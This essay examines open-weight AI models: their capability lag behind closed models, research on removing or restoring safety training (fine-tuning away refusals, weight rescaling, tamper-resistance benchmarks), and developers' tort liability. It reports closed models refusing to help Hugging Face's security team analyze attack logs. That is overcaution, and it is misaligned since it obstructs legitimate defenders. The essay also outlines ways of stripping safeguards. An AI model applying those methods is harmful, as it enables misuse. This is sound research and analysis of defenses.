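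AISI made the estimate by matching each open-weight model with the earlier closed model that performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a lag of four months. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a lag of nearly seven months. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and the networks had no active defenders. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who tried again when V4-Pro sometimes refused.

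Later results are consistent with that estimate. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Epoch AI, a research group, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. AISI had warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would match the sudden advances closed models had made that spring. By November, open-weight models had matched a good part of those advances. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published that month, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

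A lag of this kind limits what any single developer's safeguard can achieve. Suppose two open-weight models are equally capable, but getting around the refusals takes 20 units of effort for one and 2 for the other. Someone intent on misuse needs only one of them, so the threshold is 2. It stays at 2 if the more careful developer strengthens its safeguard from 20 to 200, but rises tenfold if the less careful one goes from 2 to 20. Each developer can truthfully argue that its own safeguards make little difference while the other's are weak. If both drop their safeguards for that reason, the threshold falls to zero.

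The substitution argument is much weaker for casual users. It assumes that people know about the alternative and will get it, which casual users don't do. Getting a working substitute can also take a person longer than the lag between release dates, since the newest open-weight models need data-center hardware.

### Whom restriction delays

Some critics take the substitution argument further and say that restricting access to weights can make matters worse. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes argues that when governments or companies restrict models without offering a supervised alternative, demand moves to places where nobody can see it. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors before US authorities broke it up, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited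 AI tools. He adds that safeguards on closed models can also be removed, since researchers undid one model's safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20.

This evidence shows that some people get around restrictions, but not that restrictions fail, since neither the smuggling case nor the survey measures how many people gave up. The survey also covers office workers who evaded company bans to use a convenient tool, and they aren't comparable to attackers. Gomes is more persuasive about countries that cannot train their own models and would come to depend on foreign providers. He proposes building controls into the processors that run the models, which would leave the weights open.

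Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns the dispute into a mathematical model. Sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic adversaries and defenders all want a capability that a developer already has. If the developer withholds it, each group finds a substitute after a random delay, at an average rate of λ per year. A release adds to a group's expected capability only to the extent that the group would not have found a substitute by then. After *t* years, the amount it adds is:

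q × e^(−λt)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's illustrative rates (λ) are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If *q* is 1 for both groups, a release adds 0.39 to the adversaries' expected capability after one year and 0.50 to the defenders', so withholding the model would hold back defenders more. But the release adds nearly the full 1 for opportunistic adversaries, the people a removable safeguard might stop, because they have almost no other route and their λ is near zero.

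Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by giving defenders a head start. It first released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 arrived with similar abilities within about five months. In Commey's model, a head start works only if defenders finish deploying protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at an average rate of 0.5 a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

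Commey also compares releasing weights with removable safeguards and releasing them with almost none. He assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards, so these have no effect on that group. In a simplified version of the model, the net benefit of including them is:

(δm − βfd − b)/ρ + I

Opportunistic misuse would cost *m* a year without safeguards, which deter a share δ of it. Safeguards also slow legitimate defensive work by a share *f*. The resulting loss depends on the defenders' capability (*d*) and the harm prevented by each unit of capability (β). The remaining terms are the other benefits lost to refusals (*b*), the discount rate (ρ), and the lasting damage that safeguards avoid (*I*). With Commey's illustrative figures and β set to 1, safeguards are worth including if they deter more than about a third of the cost of opportunistic misuse. He assumes they deter 62%.

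Commey then ran a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for his assumptions, so they are not probabilities. When he widened the ranges, safeguarded open weights led controlled access by only 33.4% to 32.3%. The pattern of the results is more informative than the percentages. Safeguards do best when casual misuse is moderate. When casual misuse is very low, safeguards aren't worth the inconvenience, and when it is severe, delaying or withholding the weights does better.

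The model treats δ as fixed, but the threshold model suggests that δ falls as stripped copies become easier to find. It should also be a share of harm, not of people. In the example with 1,000 misusers, leaving out the five most dangerous, the safeguard stopped 90% of the people but only 49% of the harm. That 49% is still above the break-even point of a third, but by a much smaller margin than 90% would be.

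The burden on legitimate users is easier to observe. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's security team asked commercial closed models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey reports that the models refused because the records contained real attack commands, and that the team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The refusals obstructed the victim of an attack. With open weights, a skilled defender can at least remove a safeguard that gets in the way, so removability lowers *f* as well as δ.

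Developers could estimate *f* by giving security teams realistic work and counting the refusals. Estimating δ is much harder, because people who run a model on their own computers and give up when it refuses leave no record that the developer can see.

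## Safeguards built to survive modification

To stop a determined user, a safeguard has to keep working after that user has modified the model. Refusal training can't do this because it changes how a model responds to dangerous requests but leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Researchers have tried two main alternatives. One is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, which has worked in some experiments, although researchers disagree about how well. The other is to train a finished model so that it is hard to modify, which has mostly failed.

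### What refusal training leaves in the weights

Refusal training changes little in a model, as measurements of the safety gap show. The safety gap compares the product of a model's accuracy and its compliance with dangerous requests before and after someone removes the safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues measured it in five of Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They tested accuracy with the biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Removing the safeguards hardly affected accuracy, but compliance rose from under 5% in most of the models to as much as 95%.

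The smallest model answered about 55% of the questions correctly and the largest about 85%. Guessing alone scores 25%, so after correcting for it, the smallest model knew about 40% of the answers and the largest about 80%. With safeguards intact, nearly all the models scored below 0.05 on the combined measure, whatever their size. The gap therefore widened as models grew, and testing only the released versions would not have revealed it.

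Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern. The evidence covers only two model families, both now old, but the trend should continue wherever refusal training is the only safeguard, because more capable models know more. Developers also can't count on the removal of refusals to make a model less useful. Fine-tuning the refusals away lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but editing them out of the weights directly did almost no damage.

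### Models that never learned

Filtering the training data is meant to lower a model's accuracy rather than its compliance. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered data, and the others on data from which the researchers had removed documents about hazardous biology.

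They began with a list of terms common in such documents and flagged any text containing at least two of them. The strict filter discarded everything it flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A lighter version passed the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which restored those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

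The original WMDP test couldn't reliably show whether the filtering had worked, because a model that always picks the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and they showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

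The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the hazardous topics. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights) on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those methods but did not raise the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

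Running 10,000 steps costs little. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost around $70 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Vonk used for GLM-5.3. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more, and they expect the main obstacle to be the training material. Building the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that a good dataset for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help.

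As with stripping, however, one person could restore the filtered knowledge and share the result. Filtering may still reduce the number of people willing to do so. A hobbyist who objects to refusals can strip all of them at once and publish a model that thousands of people want for ordinary reasons. Restoring knowledge of dangerous pathogens takes specialized work on one subject, and far fewer people want the result.

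A more obvious gap in filtering is that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards survived both fine-tuning and access to the abstract.

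O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact in an abstract, but less so for an AI agent that can search hundreds of papers and combine them for a novice who couldn't follow any of them. Casper and colleagues point out that experts search the web better than novices do, and that models with more expertise may also search better, but they know of no direct test in large models. If expertise does help models search, filtering would make a model worse at finding and using dangerous papers as well as at remembering them.

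How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works for whole fields of science or engineering but not for tendencies such as toxicity or for some narrow scientific topics. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can catch, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help from almost any text. Attacking and defending computers require much the same knowledge, so nobody yet knows whether filtering could limit a model's ability to do one without limiting its ability to do the other. Developers have filtered out very different material, from sexual images for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to hazardous biology and chemistry for gpt-oss, and success with one kind is little evidence that filtering will work for another.

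### Is the resistance real?

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues disputed the main result of *Deep Ignorance* in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the model's resistance to tampering is an artifact of its parameterization, the particular set of numbers that produces its behavior. Different sets of numbers can produce identical behavior, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12, but further training may change one set much faster than another.

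Their argument works even in a model with only two weights, *a* and *b*. Suppose the input *x* is either 1 or −1, the correct output is *x* itself, and the model computes:

output = a × b × x

If *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the output is always 0, so it contains no information about the right answer. But a small change to *a* would improve the output, and one training step of the right size moves *a* to 1 and makes the model perfect. If *a* and *b* are both 0, the output is also always 0, but changing either weight alone makes no difference, so training has no effect. A developer therefore can't guarantee slow relearning just by showing that a model lacks some knowledge.

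To test this on the *Deep Ignorance* models, Rosati and colleagues rescaled some weights in ways that cancel out, leaving each model's behavior unchanged. The rescaling needed no training and almost no computation. They then fine-tuned each version three times for 293 steps and recorded its average accuracy on the training examples and on unseen ones.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on unseen examples |
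|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling erased the filtered model's disadvantage on the training examples. On unseen examples, which are better evidence of usable knowledge, it reduced the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 14.7 points to 6.0. It is hard to tell whether the remaining gap is real, because each version had only three runs and the filtered model's results varied by about five points. The last row also complicates the case for filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, because an unfiltered model with all its biology knowledge looked as resistant as a filtered one.

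Rosati and colleagues write in their introduction that the original results are "simply artifacts" of parameterization, a stronger claim than these figures support. Their attack differed from the one in *Deep Ignorance* and was much shorter, and the table compares a filtered model at a favorable scale with an unfiltered model at its original scale. Later in the paper, they limit the conclusion to these runs and say that filtering can still be useful. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

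The critique weakens the claim that filtering prevents relearning more than the claim that it makes relearning harder. It does show that *Deep Ignorance* somewhat overestimated the difficulty, since an attacker could speed up relearning with almost no extra effort. Tests of durability should therefore let the attacker rescale the model first.

### Training finished models to resist change

Filtering has to happen before training, but a developer may discover a dangerous ability only afterward. Most methods for that case start with unlearning, extra training that suppresses a model's abilities in one area. Some then train the model against simulated tampering so that the suppression lasts. Inventors often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best methods fail after several hundred fine-tuning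 steps when other researchers test them.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) investigated why the results differ so much by studying two methods, RepNoise and Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR). TAR's inventors had reported that it withstood up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps in tests against 28 "adversaries." For hazardous biology, 20 of the 28 used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings, and the main result averaged all 28.

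Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, changing only the random choices made during training. The originally reported scores fell within the range they found, so TAR's developers had not misreported them. But the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions above 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning. The original RepNoise tests were run with random shuffling of the training examples switched off. With shuffling on, some runs of the same attack made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

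An average hides this because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If a single attempt works with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack's average success rate understates the risk when the attacker can retry. An attack that succeeds one time in five (*p* = 0.2) has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 89% chance in ten.

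The tests were also misleading about whether the models had lost the knowledge. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology questions, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behavior that RepNoise was supposed to remove. Harmless examples can't teach a model how to do harm, so the model must still have had the ability.

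Qi and colleagues conclude that developers should say exactly which attacks a safeguard withstands, not that such methods are worthless. They compare this with the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a more standardized test in *TamperBench*. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra protection, and searched for the most effective settings each time. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. The tampering succeeded on all 21 models. Every model scored above 0.74 under the worst attack, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how compliant, specific and convincing a model's harmful answers are. In early tests, models with 32 billion and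 70 billion parameters were about as vulnerable.

Only TAR noticeably reduced the worst result, from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the model's general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would release a model that had lost so much ability, and few users would want it.

Some of the methods did better against weaker tampering. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its examples harmful. After this attack, one model's harmfulness score was 0.07 when a method named Booster had been tuned for the attack, down from 0.56 with Booster's default settings. A company might do something similar by accident if it adapts a model with mostly harmless data that includes a few harmful examples. These methods could help the customers of companies that build on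 open-weight models, even if they can't stop a determined attacker.

### Removing one ability and keeping its neighbors

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, November 2026) sets three requirements for a method of removing a dangerous ability that a developer finds in a finished model. The method should remove the ability, withstand attempts to restore it, and leave related skills intact. Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, used harmless substitutes for dangerous abilities, including knowledge of geography and film directors and the ability to program in Perl. They tested methods on models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters, and none of the methods met all three requirements.

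Protected models could often recognize facts that they would not state. Two protected versions of a model refused all 159 questions about geography, such as what the capital of Canada is. The researchers also asked them about candidate cities one at a time. When the candidates included the right city, the models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. One weakness of this result is that a smaller model had proposed the candidates, and its most frequent suggestion was right slightly more often across all the questions than the protected models' choices. Other experiments in the study also found that models could recognize answers they did not produce.

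Removing a skill exposed a conflict between the second and third requirements. When Proud and Fram edited every layer of a model to suppress Perl, its success rate on programming problems fell slowly at first, then dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. A drop this sudden makes it hard to stop at the right moment, and many of these edits damaged a neighboring programming language before they had removed enough Perl. Editing a single layer met the limits on side effects in all five runs, but training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability each time.

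Numerical rounding made some attacks look weaker than they were. Developers often train models with high-precision weights and release them at lower precision, and the rounding can erase small changes to a weight. In the gentlest attack on a model whose ability to write Perl had been removed, rounding erased 82% of the recovered ability. Somewhat stronger attacks lost almost none of it. A tester who tried only the gentlest attack could therefore wrongly conclude that the safeguard was durable.

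Proud and Fram also tried four ways of finding the weights or internal features behind an ability before removing it. None clearly did better than untargeted editing. They conclude that unlearning applied to a finished model is not yet enough to show that an open-weight release is safe.

Their experiments don't show that removal is impossible, and tests of single facts can't represent the long chains of steps a real weapons project would need. They argue that now is the time to work on the problem, because open-weight models have not yet reached the level where removal becomes critical. That reasoning is harder to accept for cyberattacks, where the AI Security Institute has found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to a closed model released only five months earlier.

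### Suppressing knowledge during training

If editing a finished model comes too late, a developer could suppress dangerous knowledge while the model is still learning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined this with filtering, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Glarou and Jaggi removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. During training, they followed every 50 ordinary steps with one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text.

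Durability was measured by how much medical text it took to make a protected model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. In the largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, filtering alone lasted for 100,000 tokens, and unlearning applied after training lasted for 150,000. Suppression during training raised the figure to 2.09 million, about 20 times as much as filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, starting at three times in the smallest model. The largest model lost little general ability, though performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, fell slightly more than under filtering alone.

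The factor of 20 is less impressive than it sounds, because 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model trained on. That figure can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the measures differ. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, whereas answering questions requires the facts. On medical questions, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one at the end of the attack. Rosati and colleagues' objection applies here too, since a rescaled model might need less text. The growth with model size is more encouraging, if it continues in models hundreds of times larger.

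Filtering out individual words and fragments instead of whole documents might also help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) recommends this approach and reports that it preserves more useful ability and works better as models grow. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, token-level filtering roughly doubled the amount of text needed compared with document filtering. It still removes text related to a dangerous ability instead of the ability itself, so some useful knowledge is lost too.

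### What developers' choices reveal

A developer that mainly wanted to prevent severe misuse would have good reason to work on durable safeguards, because refusal training can't stop the people the developer should worry about most. It would probably filter hazardous biology from the training data, have a capable team try to restore the missing knowledge, and publish the results, as OpenAI did when it tested modified versions of gpt-oss. Most developers have not reported taking these steps.

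One innocent explanation for the lack of durable safeguards is that the methods are immature. A developer can reasonably reject a method that cuts a model's general knowledge score by more than half or that fails when someone repeats the test. Filtering the training data is more promising and takes little computing power, but a developer must commit to it before training begins. Correcting a poor filter may mean retraining the model. Companies that adapt someone else's model don't have this option.

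The same excuse is weaker for worst-case testing, which doesn't require a durable safeguard. Dombrowski and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues have published free tools for it, and fine-tuning a model costs very little compared with training one. Casper and colleagues note that the tools are incomplete, and a developer might keep its results private to avoid revealing which models' safeguards are worth removing. But outsiders have more reason to doubt that severe misuse was a developer's main concern if it publishes no such tests than if it tests its safeguards and reports that they fail.

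## Whether removable safeguards protect developers in court

A developer may also avoid worst-case testing because a plaintiff could use the results against it in court. Refusal training appeals to the developer's lawyers because, if someone uses a model to do harm, they can argue that the developer took care and that a wrongdoer undid the training.

American courts have had little chance to test that argument. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists the first major batch of injury lawsuits over general-purpose models. All of them concern services that companies run on their own servers, such as ChatGPT and Character.AI's chatbots, and none involves a modified open-weight model. Predictions about how courts would treat copies with their safeguards removed therefore rest on general doctrine and on cases about other dangerous things.

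In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks. A hobbyist removes the refusals and uploads the altered copy, which an extortion gang uses to disable a hospital's computers. A patient dies because the doctors can't read her records. Her family can't reach the gang, so it sues the developer for negligence, the general claim in American law for harm caused by carelessness. The family must prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was a factual cause of her death, and that the link was close enough to count as a "proximate" cause.

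### Duty to strangers

It is no defense that the developer never dealt with the patient. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage, including when the risk comes from enabling someone else's crime.

The developer's best hope at this step is a ruling that, as a matter of policy, companies that publish weights owe no such duty. Judges sometimes make such rulings for whole categories of conduct, holding, for example, that car dealers need not check whether customers have a driver's license. But Florida's supreme court held in 2008 that a possessor of anthrax had a duty to guard it against theft and criminal use. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts may have to limit the duty in order to preserve what he calls externalized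 benefits, meaning benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. But he rejects the view, which he finds among some people in the industry, that a developer should never be liable for misuse.

A court could compare an open-weight model to a car, because it has many ordinary uses, or to anthrax, to the extent that its weights contain a rare and dangerous ability. Refusal training hardly affects which comparison the court prefers, because it leaves that ability in place. Filtering the training data would help the developer more, because it changes what the developer releases.

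Liability also depends on the kind of harm. Negligence law protects people's bodies and property, but it covers purely financial loss and emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. A person who loses savings to a scam, or whose face appears in a sexual deepfake, may have no negligence claim against the developer, whether or not the model had a safeguard. Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill part of this gap by extending the duty of care. Until they do, the threat of a negligence suit gives developers little reason to prevent several of the harms that refusals are best at preventing.

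### Breach and the cost of precautions

A developer breaches its duty if it leaves out a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. A common way to make this exact is the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand. The developer owes a precaution if:

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the possible loss, p₀ is the chance of that loss without the precaution, and p₁ is the chance with it. Suppose the attack on the hospital could cause $500 million of harm and has a 1% chance of happening without any safeguard, and the developer has two options.

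| Precaution | Cost | Chance of the loss afterward | Expected harm prevented | Does the developer owe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable safeguard | $2 million | 0.2% | $4 million | Yes |
| Removable safeguard | $200,000 | 0.98% | $100,000 | Not on this harm alone |

A developer that has installed the removable safeguard still has a duty to install the durable one. Adding it would cut the chance of harm from 0.98% to 0.2% and prevent another $3.9 million of expected harm at a cost of $2 million. The developer can cite the model's refusals to rebut a claim that it did nothing, but not a claim that it left out a precaution worth taking.

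The developer may still have a duty to include the removable safeguard. If it also prevents more than $100,000 of expected harm to people who never look for a copy with the safeguard removed, such as a distressed customer of a shopping assistant, the total expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Refusal training probably passes this test for any popular model.

The developer's strongest reply is that nobody sells a durable safeguard for $2 million. *B* includes lost usefulness as well as money, so a method that costs $2 million to install and makes the model worth $3 million less to its users would have a *B* of $5 million and fail the test. The developer could add that methods for protecting a finished model are not yet reliable. Filtering the training data is a cheap alternative for biology but is unproven for hacking, so a plaintiff hurt by a pathogen would have a stronger case on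 this point than the patient's family.

The family could also argue that the developer should not have released the weights. Ramakrishnan points out that a company can be negligent simply for releasing something too dangerous, as American courts have held in drug cases. In the example, withholding the weights would prevent at most $5 million of expected harm, which is probably much less than a widely used open-weight model is worth to the public. If the possible loss were $500 billion, the expected harm would be $5 billion, and the developer would need a far stronger reason to release them.

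Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted, and they look to what other companies do for guidance. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND primer by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, says that when most of an industry takes a precaution, courts usually regard omitting it as strong evidence of negligence. Refusal training is such a precaution, so a developer that omits it starts at a disadvantage. Avoiding that disadvantage is probably the most dependable legal benefit of a removable safeguard.

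Following custom is not a complete defense, however. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, though few tugs carried them. A jury could likewise find that developers as a group do too little testing of modified models. Refusal training also falls short of the RAND primer's advice, which is to use reasonably robust safeguards and, as a separate precaution, to release models in ways that make third parties less likely to remove them. A developer that publishes weights with ordinary refusal training has done little to make removal less likely.

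### Whether the safeguard would have changed anything

To prove factual cause, the family must first show that the gang used this model. Ramakrishnan notes that this is harder with open weights, because a downloaded copy, unlike a model behind an API, leaves no records on the developer's servers. This gives the developer an incentive to choose the riskier kind of release, though the incentive is weaker because a jury might hold that choice against it. Mackenzie Arnold similarly warned, in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer, that if the law penalizes companies whose weights are stolen but not those that give them away, some may publish their weights to avoid liability.

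The family must also show that the developer's breach, and not just its model, caused the harm. Courts normally ask whether the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented it. In the Hand example, the durable safeguard cuts the risk from 1% to 0.2%, so it would have prevented 80% of such attacks, and the family could easily show that leaving it out caused the harm. The removable safeguard would have prevented only 2% of them, so the family could not show causation if the developer had left out only that.

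Suppose the developer had trained the model to refuse nothing. The family could call that careless, but the developer could reply that the gang would otherwise have used a copy with its safeguards removed. This reply is stronger the easier the safeguards are to remove, so the rules on causation give developers almost no reason to add removable safeguards against severe harm by determined users. The rules give them a much better reason where an ordinary user is hurt, because a refusal might well have stopped that person.

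A developer that left out a worthwhile precaution could still argue in court that the gang would have switched to another company's model. This substitution argument is most convincing when several equally capable models are available. The lag between open-weight and closed models matters less here than how many open-weight models the gang could have chosen from on the day of the attack.

Courts sometimes require less proof of causation. In a case that Ramakrishnan discusses, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that a jury may infer causation if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened. When women harmed by the drug DES couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken, California's supreme court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Both approaches might help the family if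 it has strong evidence that the developer was careless. But market shares would be hard to apply to AI models, which aren't interchangeable as the DES pills were. One model might have been able to carry out the attack and another not.

### The remover as an intervening cause

Developers would most like their safeguards to help them on the question of proximate cause. If a hobbyist removes a model's refusals and a gang then uses it to attack a hospital, both are to blame before the developer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that defeating a safeguard breaks the chain of causation, provided that doing so took sophistication.

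The modern trend in American courts is less generous to defendants. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat a third party's misuse as an intervening cause that ends the defendant's liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, adds that a crime does not free a defendant whose conduct was negligent because it made that crime likely. If publishing the weights was careless because people would remove the model's safeguards and use it to attack hospitals, the developer can't avoid liability by pointing out that people did so.

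Developers can now very easily foresee that someone will strip a model's safeguards, because so many stripped copies exist and they appear so soon. Defendants often try to describe an accident so narrowly that nobody could have predicted it. In cases about AI agents, according to Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), plaintiffs describe the risk in general terms, while defendants stress the peculiar chain of events. Abungu proposes that courts treat broad categories of harm, including misuse, as foreseeable when they decide whether a developer owes a duty. A plaintiff harmed through a stripped copy hardly needs such a general description, because even a detailed one (someone removes the refusals, posts the copy and a criminal downloads it) describes something that happens all the time.

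An attack may be harder to foresee than the removal of the safeguards. According to the RAND primer, most American courts would hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling harm that was reasonably foreseeable, but some require the harm to be especially foreseeable. Public warnings and other developers' precautions count against the defendant, but it can argue that this kind of harm had never happened before. That argument should help more in the first case over an AI-assisted pathogen than in the tenth case over ransomware.

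Some courts might also protect developers regardless of what misuse they foresaw. Van der Merwe and colleagues point to gun manufacturers, which some courts have shielded from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because the courts thought such liability would be bad for society. States have disagreed about whether to protect gun manufacturers, and they may also disagree about AI developers. An attack that spread across the country could lead to suits in dozens of states, with rules that favor the developer in only some of them.

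At this step, a safeguard helps the developer roughly in proportion to how hard it is to remove. If a hobbyist removed a model's refusals in ten minutes, a jury may still blame the hobbyist, but a judge is unlikely to end the case on that ground. The developer would have a better argument if the wrongdoer had needed to restore knowledge that the developer had filtered out of the training data. Fewer people would attempt that, so the developer could more plausibly claim not to have expected it.

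### Safety documents as evidence

Developers often describe the weaknesses of their safeguards in their publications, as OpenAI did in its model card for gpt-oss. A plaintiff could use such a statement to prove that the company foresaw the misuse. The company could use the same document to show that it had studied the risk before releasing the model.

Plaintiffs and developers are already arguing over safety testing in court. In a suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after conversations with ChatGPT, the complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. Neither claim is a court finding, but the dispute shows that a record of testing can help either party.

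Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from investigating risks. A test that finds a danger may supply evidence of causation that a plaintiff would otherwise lack. It may also expose the company to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when a defendant consciously disregarded a serious risk. Makers of toxic substances have faced the same incentive. He thinks strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful, wouldn't solve the problem, because evidence of bad conduct would still raise the damages.

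Developers have only a limited legal incentive to avoid testing their models with the safeguards removed. A developer that never runs such a test still can't plausibly claim it didn't know people would remove them, and a court can hold it to what it should have known. Ignorance protects it better against punitive damages, which depend on what it actually knew about the resulting danger. The report of a worst-case test is therefore the most sensitive document. Few developers publish one, which is consistent with Ramakrishnan's argument, though cost and indifference would also explain it.

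Many of these disputes will end without a ruling. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five of the early chatbot cases, and the RAND primer predicts that the cost of litigation will push other defendants to settle too. Even a safeguard that wouldn't defeat a claim in court is worth having if it makes the plaintiff's lawyers less confident and lowers the settlement amount.

### Free releases and license terms

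Many developers give their weights away, and giving software away has rarely led to liability. In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) attributes this to licenses that disclaim liability, a tradition of forbearance in open-source communities, and the difficulty of pursuing scattered and often anonymous contributors. These habits and practical obstacles don't amount to a rule that donors are immune.

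Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues against exempting open AI releases from liability. He sees the case for an exemption as a version of the doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits, which has since fallen out of favor. He compares open releases to donated food and blood. Under judge-made law, a donor's generosity did not affect liability, and legislatures later created limited protections. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would also hold open and closed models to the same standard, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions.

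The objection to liability is that developers will stop giving models away if they can be sued. Ramakrishnan's point about externalized benefits partly supports this, since a developer earns little from a free model to cover a judgment. But courts can weigh those benefits when deciding whether the release was reasonable, as they do under the Hand formula. Developers would need a full exemption only if courts could not be trusted to do so.

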